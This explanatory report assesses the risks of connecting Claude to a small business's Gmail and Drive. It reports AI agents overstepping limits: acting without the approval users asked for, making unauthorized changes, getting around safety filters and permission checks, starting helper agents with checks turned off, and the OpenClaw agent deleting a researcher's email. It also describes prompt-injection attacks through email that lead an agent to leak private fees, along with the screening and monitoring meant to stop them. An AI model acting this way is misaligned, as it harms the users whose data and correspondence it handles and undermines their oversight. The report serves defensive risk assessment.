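Drive is less exposed than an inbox, but Claude can also read the files that clients and freelancers share with Nina. Strangers can also put text in email attachments. Claude's searches skip spam by default, but an email with hidden instructions may not look like spam. It could also come from someone Nina knows, such as Dana, who might forward another person's message without reading it to the end.

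### What sending adds

When Claude could only read and draft, hidden instructions could spoil a summary or a draft, but Nina still had to send the draft herself. Now Claude can read a stranger's text, search Nina's private mail and send what it finds to an outside address in one task.

Suppose Nina asks Claude to answer the new inquiries, and one of them contains hidden instructions. If Claude followed those instructions, it could look up the fees she charges Dana and include them in its reply. Nina's account permissions wouldn't prevent this.

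Sharing a Drive folder with an outsider could be worse than sending one email, since the outsider would also see files that Nina adds later. An attacker could also have Claude write to people she knows, such as Dana, who would be more likely to trust a false payment request from Nina's real address. Some attackers might want to do damage rather than steal, for instance by having Claude trash files or create an email filter that keeps working after the chat ends.

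Blocking the sending and sharing tools prevents the most obvious leaks of private data, but others may be possible. The technology news site VentureBeat describes a demonstration in which PromptArmor used prompt injection to extract private data from Claude Cowork, despite restrictions meant to contain it. The attack worked on two Claude models, including Opus 4.5, which was then Anthropic's most capable. It didn't involve the Gmail or Drive connector, and Anthropic has since released several models that are more resistant to prompt injection.

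### Model training and screening

Claude's resistance to hidden instructions is the first defense. It is part of the model, so it doesn't depend on which approval mode the user chooses. But it is a learned tendency, so an attack that differs from those used in training may still succeed.

Claims of authority are a particular concern in email, where anyone can write that the boss has already agreed to something. A review of an earlier system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports that resistance to indirect injection had improved, but lists Mythos 5.1's acceptance of authorization claims it can't verify as a relative weakness.

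Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* advises developers to put outside text between clear markers and tell the model never to treat it as instructions. The markers make it easier for the model to recognize where outside text begins and ends, but the method still depends on the model following that rule.

The second defense is a separate screening step. When Claude Code retrieves a file, a web page or the result of a tool call, Anthropic checks it for attempts to take control of Claude. If something looks suspicious, Claude receives the content with a warning. Anthropic doesn't mention removing the suspicious text, so the protection depends on the screening detecting the attack and on Claude heeding the warning.

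Anthropic describes this screening as part of Auto mode and doesn't make clear whether it also runs in Manual mode. A user who switches to Manual to approve every email might therefore lose a layer of protection without knowing it.

### Checks on actions and approval

If hidden instructions get past both the model and the screening, Auto mode can still block the resulting action, because an automated check compares what Claude is about to do with what the user asked for. The mismatch is obvious if the user asked for a summary and Claude tries to email a stranger. It is much harder to spot if the user asked for a reply and Claude adds an extra paragraph because of the hidden instructions.

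Anthropic designed the check in Claude Code never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave Auto mode or run the command personally. The check also has rules about where confidential information may go, and it looks up whether a code repository is public, private or trusted before Claude publishes anything there.

These rules are harder to apply to email because an email address doesn't show whether its owner should see Nina's fees, whereas a repository has a setting for who can see it. Anthropic hasn't explained how it adapts the rules to Gmail. Claude can also skip the check for a sending tool set to "Always allow".

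A person asked to approve an action is in the same position as the check. Nina would probably reject an email she hadn't asked for to an unknown address. But she might not notice an extra sentence in the ninth of ten replies, and the approval step can't undo anything Claude has already done with tools that don't require approval.

Google Cloud says the main risk when people approve each step is that "overly trusting users" will approve harmful actions. It warns that when an agent acts without waiting for approval, security depends entirely on the agent's programming. Auto mode falls between these two approaches.

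VentureBeat reports that Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, reviewed Cowork and objected that it isn't fair to tell non-programmers to watch for suspicious actions that may indicate an attack. His objection applies even more to Gmail, where many users have never heard of prompt injection. They can still check whether they know the recipient and whether they asked for the email without any technical knowledge.

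### Google's advice and Model Armor

In its setup guide for the Workspace servers, Google warns that hidden instructions in emails and documents could let an attacker change, steal or delete a user's data. It advises users to connect only trusted applications, avoid having the AI process material from unverified sources, and review everything the AI does.

The advice about unverified sources is hard to follow in Gmail. A studio that wants help with new inquiries needs Claude to read email from strangers. Nina could limit Claude to threads with existing clients, but she would lose much of the benefit. Reviewing every action is practical in Manual mode, but in Auto mode the user often sees an email only after Claude has sent it.

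Google also requires developers who use its Workspace servers to screen the text going to and from the AI. They can use Model Armor, Google's filter, or another method that they document so that users can accept the risk. Anthropic presumably relies on its own screening for the ready-made connectors, though its description of that screening doesn't mention Google's requirement.

Model Armor is mainly relevant to businesses with a custom connector, because they have their own Google Cloud project where an administrator can turn it on. Once on, it inspects tool calls and responses throughout the project and can block those that match its filters. Unlike Anthropic's screening, it can therefore stop a malicious email from reaching Claude. But it can still miss a well-disguised attack, and Google warns that stricter settings may block more harmless text.

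An administrator should review Google's sample command for turning on the filter before using it. It specifies filters for malicious links and dangerous content but none for prompt injection, so the administrator should check that the settings cover that too. The command also turns on logging, which makes Model Armor record the full text it inspects. A law firm could end up with copies of confidential client emails in a log that its technical staff can read.

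Model Armor is available only in certain regions, and Google warns that using it elsewhere may break rules about where data must stay. Changes to its settings can also affect other AI services in the same project.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic's best-known evidence on prompt injection comes from Trajectory Labs, an outside company it paid to test Claude Code and OpenAI's competing programming tool, Codex. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have caused harm the user couldn't reverse, such as financial fraud or the theft of private data or a password.

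| Model | Mode | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, on average | No permission checks | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review, Codex's comparable mode | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

The figures are better evidence about the Claude models than about Auto mode, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded even without any permission checks. That is about two in 2,160 if Anthropic averaged the same three models, which left Auto mode almost nothing to stop. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the automated review made a much larger difference, although it still let 42 of 720 attacks through.

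The 720 attempts against each model are 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so they aren't independent tests. A model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. If each scenario counts as one test, a perfect score is still statistically consistent with similar attacks succeeding up to about 4% of the time. With 720 independent tests, that limit would be about 0.4%. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is uncertain for the same reason, since its 42 failures could come from as few as five scenarios.

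Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't part of the comparison. This could have made the test harder for Claude than for GPT-5.6 Sol if attacks that work on one Claude model tend to work on its successors, or easier if Anthropic had already trained the newer models to resist what worked on Opus 4.7. A determined attacker would adjust the attacks to their target model, which no one did in this test.

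The test also didn't involve Gmail or Drive. Both programming tools used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions. The attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often when it worked from browser screenshots than when its tools returned text. The Gmail connector returns text, so the browser results may be a poor guide to how either company's model would handle email.

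Trajectory Labs tested the versions available on 17 July 2026, and both companies have changed their products since. Anthropic noted in August that OpenAI had just released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the results.

### A later attack on Auto mode

Auto mode could still be vulnerable despite a perfect score in July. On 27 August, Willison (2026) reported that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher he considers among the most credible in the field, had found an attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 in Auto mode. Rehberger put its success rate at 80%. In a few cases, the automated check blocked Claude's attempt to stop the harmful code after it had started running.

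The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs measured how often a fixed set of attacks worked, while Rehberger searched for one that did. His attack relied on running code, so it wouldn't work the same way through an email tool. But it shows that one person could find a reliable way past the defenses within weeks of a test in which no attack had succeeded.

### Results in Anthropic's system cards

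Anthropic publishes its own test results in a system card, a report that accompanies each major model. The Opus 5 system card gives the share of attacks that succeeded against several models working in a browser without extra safeguards. In the table below, "extended thinking" is a setting in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

| Model | With extended thinking | Without extended thinking |
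|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 4.30% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | Not given here |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 1.01% |

Opus 5 resisted attacks much better than Opus 4.8. But a more capable model isn't always more resistant. Attacks worked on Mythos 5 about thirty times as often as on the smaller Sonnet 5. The choice of model can therefore affect how safe it is to let Claude read email from strangers.

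With Auto mode's safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is better evidence for the safeguards than the Trajectory Labs evaluation, because some of these attacks succeeded without them. However, the test covered browsing, and Anthropic ran it on its own product.

An attacker can keep emailing the same inbox, so the success rate over repeated attempts matters more than the rate for a single attempt. In a general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Sending 15 emails costs almost nothing, and an attacker can send them to thousands of people, so even a low rate could produce some victims.

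Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it more resistant than Opus 5, but the system card cautions that it is in some respect more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions.

The caveat may concern text that users paste into a chat. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text as one area where developers may need to adapt to the new model. If the two are connected, copying a suspicious email into the chat could be riskier than letting the connector retrieve it, because pasted text arrives as part of the user's message.

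Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Its injection results are in section 5.2 of the system card, judging by the contents of Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). For users of that model, those results are a better guide than the figures for Opus 5 or Fable 5, which may not apply to it.

### Tests closer to email

VentureBeat compared safety documents from four AI companies. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it lists an internal test of connectors that used known attacks. For Anthropic's Opus 4.8, it lists a general benchmark, an attack tool and the 129 browser scenarios. A connector test is more relevant to email than a browser test, but companies have had the best chance to prepare for known attacks.

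OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 also suggest that instructions hidden in outside material are harder to resist than direct attacks. TechRepublic reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Sol in an August update, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. The direct attacks came from an automated attacker trained by OpenAI. These rates measure how often deliberate attacks worked in a test, not the chance that an ordinary email will cause a breach, which also depends on how many people send emails containing attacks.

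The two studies of approval described earlier used email and office tasks, but they measured whether people notice an assistant overstepping, not whether a stranger's email can make it overstep. A useful test of the Gmail connector would put hidden instructions in a realistic mailbox, let the attacker adapt them, and count how often private information left the account in Manual and Auto mode. Until someone publishes such a test, the browser and coding results are only a rough guide. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

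### Reducing the exposure

Users can lower the risk by limiting Claude's access to the sending tools while it reads text from strangers. Nina could block the three sending tools while Claude goes through new inquiries, and have it save drafts for her to check and send. She would also need to block share_file, or turn Drive off for that chat, to keep Claude from sharing files.

Narrow requests also help. "Summarize the three new inquiries from today" gives Claude less untrusted text to read than "deal with my inbox", and makes an unrelated action easier to spot. But the wording doesn't limit what Claude can do, so it protects less than blocking a tool does.

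Scheduled tasks need the most care because Claude can read a stranger's text while no one is watching. A scheduled task that reads incoming mail should only produce a summary or drafts.

If Claude reads an email or a file and then does something Nina didn't ask for, she should stop the task and disconnect Google before investigating. She should then check her Sent folder, Drive's activity history and Gmail's filters for anything she doesn't recognize. If Claude has emailed Dana's fee details to a stranger, Nina can only warn Dana.

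## Mistakes Claude can make without an attacker

Even when nobody is trying to trick it, Claude can mishandle an ordinary request from Nina by picking the wrong recipient, getting a date wrong or doing more than she wanted. Some of these mistakes would be easier than others to spot in an approval prompt.

| Mistake | Example | Would an approval prompt show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong person or too many people | Claude sends a quote to the wrong Tom, or replies to everyone on a thread | Yes, if Nina checks the addresses |
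| Wrong or invented content | Claude tells Dana that the printer has confirmed a date, but it hasn't | Only if Nina sees the full text and knows the facts |
| Unsuitable tone | Claude answers a complaint cheerfully | Yes, if Nina sees the full text |
| Action wider than the request | Claude shares the project folder instead of one report | Yes, if the prompt names the folder and Nina notices |
| Forgotten instruction | Nina says not to mention fees, and Claude mentions them 20 emails later | It may show the text, but Nina has to remember what she said |

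An approval prompt can't show what Claude left out. If Nina asks Claude to tell all her current clients about a holiday closure and it misses three, every email she approves will look correct.

### Choosing the wrong person or email

Many requests fit more than one email. Suppose Dana has approved two designs in the same thread, and Nina asks Claude to forward "Dana's approval" to the printer. Claude should ask which approval she means.

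*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often AI models guess in such cases. The researchers gave 11 models 201 tasks in simulated email, calendar and support-ticket tools. A program then compared each change a model made with the changes the user had authorized.

The request was ambiguous in 45 of the tasks. The models acted without asking in 38.8% of those runs, even though their instructions told them to ask. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 14 of the 45 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 17. Across all the models, the rate of acting without asking was 76.1% when the target belonged to an email thread, a recurring meeting or a group of linked tickets, and 10.6% when it was largely separate from other items. This is relevant to Gmail because much of what people ask Claude to do there involves threads.

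These rates are probably much higher than Nina would see in a normal week, because the researchers built every task around a trap. Some of the guesses may also have been reasonable. Human reviewers checked 13 of the ambiguous tasks and agreed that the model needed to ask in only 10.

An approval prompt helps less when Claude forwards the wrong email than when it uses the wrong address. Here the printer is the right recipient, and the forwarded message has the expected sender and subject. Nina would have to read the message to see that it approves the other design.

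### Doing more than the user asked

Claude may also complete a request and then do something the user didn't ask for. In one of the benchmark's tasks, a user asks for a reply to a customer about an outage, and the mistake is to also comment on a linked internal ticket. On tasks that tested for this kind of extra work, models made unauthorized changes in 11.0% of runs.

Across all kinds of traps, Opus 4.6 made an unauthorized change in 13.4% of its runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 12.4%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, at 5.5%, and Qwen 3.5 Plus had the highest, at 25.9%. About half of the runs with unauthorized changes affected someone outside the organization.

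In Manual mode, an extra action should produce an extra prompt, so it is fairly easy to catch. A single action that goes too far is harder to notice. If Nina expects a prompt about sharing the report and gets one about sharing the folder, she may not notice the difference.

The researchers also tried adding an instruction to confirm before acting. In a smaller test of 115 tasks, this cut unauthorized changes by 52% to 71% for three models, but their task completion rates fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Part of that drop may come from the test, which didn't simulate a full conversation with a user who could answer questions.

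### What Anthropic's system cards report

Anthropic has found similar behavior in newer models, though rarely. Its system card of 1 September 2026 covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, the model started helper agents with permission checks turned off. Together, these behaviors made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses, and in each case the model was trying to finish the user's task.

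That figure is hard to apply to Gmail. Sending one email can take several responses, so the rate per task would be higher, and the figure includes only cases that monitoring detected. It also covers a narrow kind of overreach, since Claude could share the wrong folder without getting around a permission check.

Anthropic also runs automated audits that put the model through simulated situations and grade its behavior. Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier models, and it was less likely to invent information it hadn't received or to report unfinished work as complete. It was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass human approval, but less willing than Mythos 5. Anthropic mainly tested the model itself rather than the Claude apps, and it acknowledges that its coverage of very long tasks is relatively thin.

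Earlier cards show that the choice of model matters. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that the model recognized these actions as transgressive while taking them. Sonnet 5 took fewer risky actions on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic rated it less aligned overall than its recent Opus and Mythos models.

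The measured rate of destructive behavior also depends heavily on the test. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the card for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, that model failed 0.8% of one test of destructive actions, compared with 25.0% for Opus 4.5. In a Claude Code test where the testers wrote the start of the model's output, Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18% to 25% of cases.

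Models can also recognize a test and behave differently because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the card for Mythos 5.2, the November model. Anthropic's reviewing system judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of that model's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Good audit results are therefore weaker evidence of how Claude will behave in a real mailbox.

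### Wrong facts and missed emails

Newer models do much better than older ones on ordinary office tasks. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models on 690 tasks in a simulated office with 500 emails, 300 calendar events, and customer, project and website records. It compared the state of the office after each task with the correct result, and counted wrong actions, such as emailing the wrong person, as harmful.

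| Model | Tasks completed correctly | Tasks with a harmful mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.3% | 8.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 16.7% |

In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 made harmful mistakes in 26% of tasks on an earlier version of the benchmark. By Styles and Miller's figures, Fable 5 failed about 16 of the 690 tasks, and about 13 of those failures were harmful. This contradicts their conclusion that the strongest models now "fail almost entirely in harmless ways".

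Sending email to the wrong address has almost disappeared from this test. The remaining mistakes mostly involve reasoning. In one task, a user wanted a meeting with a colleague only if the colleague had overdue work. The work was due that day, so it wasn't overdue yet, but the model booked the meeting anyway. Claude could make the same mistake if Nina asked it to send Dana a reminder only when the invoice was overdue. The prompt would show a polite, well-written reminder, and Nina would have to remember the due date to notice that the reminder was a day early.

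Models also sometimes mistook a partial list for a complete one. Most searches in the simulated office returned at most five results, and some models stopped after the first five. Claude's Gmail search returns 20 threads by default, so the same mistake could explain how it missed three clients in the holiday example. Nina can guard against this by asking for the list of recipients first and checking it against her own client list.

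The benchmark probably overstates the models' ability. It has been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen the answers in training, and Styles and Miller note that a real inbox is much messier than the benchmark's.

Microsoft researchers got far worse results with older models. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model setups on 206 email and productivity tasks in an invented mailbox of 65 messages, with a linked calendar, contacts and to-do list. Fixed checks and an AI judge graded the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best but passed only 33.5% of the tasks, even though 99.7% of its tool calls ran without an error. It passed 8 of the 9 tasks about folders but only 2 of the 12 that involved changing a calendar.

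The low pass rate is weak evidence of how Claude performs today. The researchers used older models and included some tasks that needed tools the models didn't have, although pass rates were even lower on the remaining tasks. Sonnet 4.5 also passed fewer of the tasks labeled basic (11.8%) than of those labeled intermediate (42.1%), which suggests that the labels or the grading were unreliable. The gap between how often tool calls worked and how often tasks were completed is more useful. When Claude reports that Gmail sent an email, Nina knows that it went out but still doesn't know whether it was the right email.

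Claude may also make up a missing fact instead of searching for it. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 factual questions that it had to answer from memory, the model declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones. Nina can ask Claude which message a price or promise came from before she approves an email that contains it.

### Tone, and what a short trial can show

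The press coverage is most useful on tone, though it contains little testing. Hawkins summarized other people's accounts, which mostly agreed that Claude finds the right emails and handles most inbox tasks well enough. He thought Claude couldn't reproduce a user's voice and that its replies might feel generic, citing the user whose emails ended with an unfamiliar "cheers". Tom's Guide advised readers to check whether Claude's emails sound like a chatbot's, but didn't report doing so itself.

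A short trial is a reasonable way to judge tone, because a habit like an odd sign-off will probably show up within a few emails, but it can easily miss rare mistakes. If Claude got one email in 50 seriously wrong, someone who tried it on 20 emails would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no serious mistake.

### The OpenClaw incident

In February 2026, after weeks of good results in a trial, the AI agent OpenClaw started deleting a Meta researcher's email. OpenClaw is a different product from Claude and its Gmail connector. The researcher, Summer Yue, is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where her job is to make AI systems do what people intend.

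According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue tested the agent on a low-stakes inbox before connecting it to her main one. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." It began deleting email anyway. Yue wrote on X that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini.

Accounts differ on how many emails the agent deleted. TechBriefly reported more than 200, and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of incidents, says hundreds. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent tried to delete emails. At a technology conference the following week, a speaker quoted by Fortune (2026) said that Yue had lost her entire inbox. Yue's own posts are the main source for the story, and the speaker's claim looks like an exaggeration. The accounts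 agree that the agent acted without the approval Yue had told it to get.

Yue blamed the loss of her instruction on context compaction, in which the software compresses the earlier part of a long session to make room when the model's context window fills. She suspected that the size of her main inbox had triggered the compaction, which would explain why the smaller test had gone well. The cause isn't certain, though, because she also says in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she had earlier deleted the instructions she could find telling the agent to be proactive, and might have missed one.

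The product was different, but Claude could also lose track of an instruction in a long task if it appears only in the conversation, such as Nina typing "don't send anything until I say so". Tool permissions are set outside the conversation, so in Manual mode Claude should still show a prompt before each email, however long the task has run. In Auto mode, she would need to set the sending tools to "Always ask" or block them.

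No such setting exists for instructions about content, such as leaving out fees. Nina can repeat the instruction partway through or split a long job into several chats. If Claude wrongly cleared out her inbox, she could probably restore the email from the trash.

### Whether the time saved is worth the mistakes

There seems to be no published measurement of how much time Claude's sending tools save. The nearest figure is from Singh and colleagues, whose runs with Sonnet 4.5 averaged 27 seconds per task. Most of those tasks failed, and the average leaves out the time a person spends writing the request and checking the result.

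The three benchmarks also don't show whether Claude makes more mistakes than people do, because they only compare models with each other. Nina sometimes emails the wrong Tom herself, and unless she knows how often, she can't tell whether a harmful mistake in 2% of tasks would be better or worse than her own record.

A rough calculation can still help her decide. If Claude saves her two minutes per email and a mistake takes an hour to fix, she gains time as long as Claude gets fewer than one email in 30 wrong. If the results from Styles and Miller carried over to her mailbox, Fable 5 would meet that standard, with a harmful mistake in about one task in 50, but Sonnet 4.6 would not, with a harmful mistake in about one in 11.

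Reading each email before Claude sends it might take her 30 seconds, or 25 minutes for 50 emails. If one of the 50 contains a mistake that would lose her an hour, reading them all saves time on average if she catches more than about 40% of such mistakes. In the two office-task studies described earlier, people who had to approve each action stopped 45% and 60% of the bad ones, so the benefit of checking routine email could be small.

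The value of reading a message before Claude sends it depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A wrong delivery date may take only an hour to correct. But if Claude sends Dana's fees to another client, Nina could lose Dana's business, which matters far more than the 30 seconds it takes to read the message.
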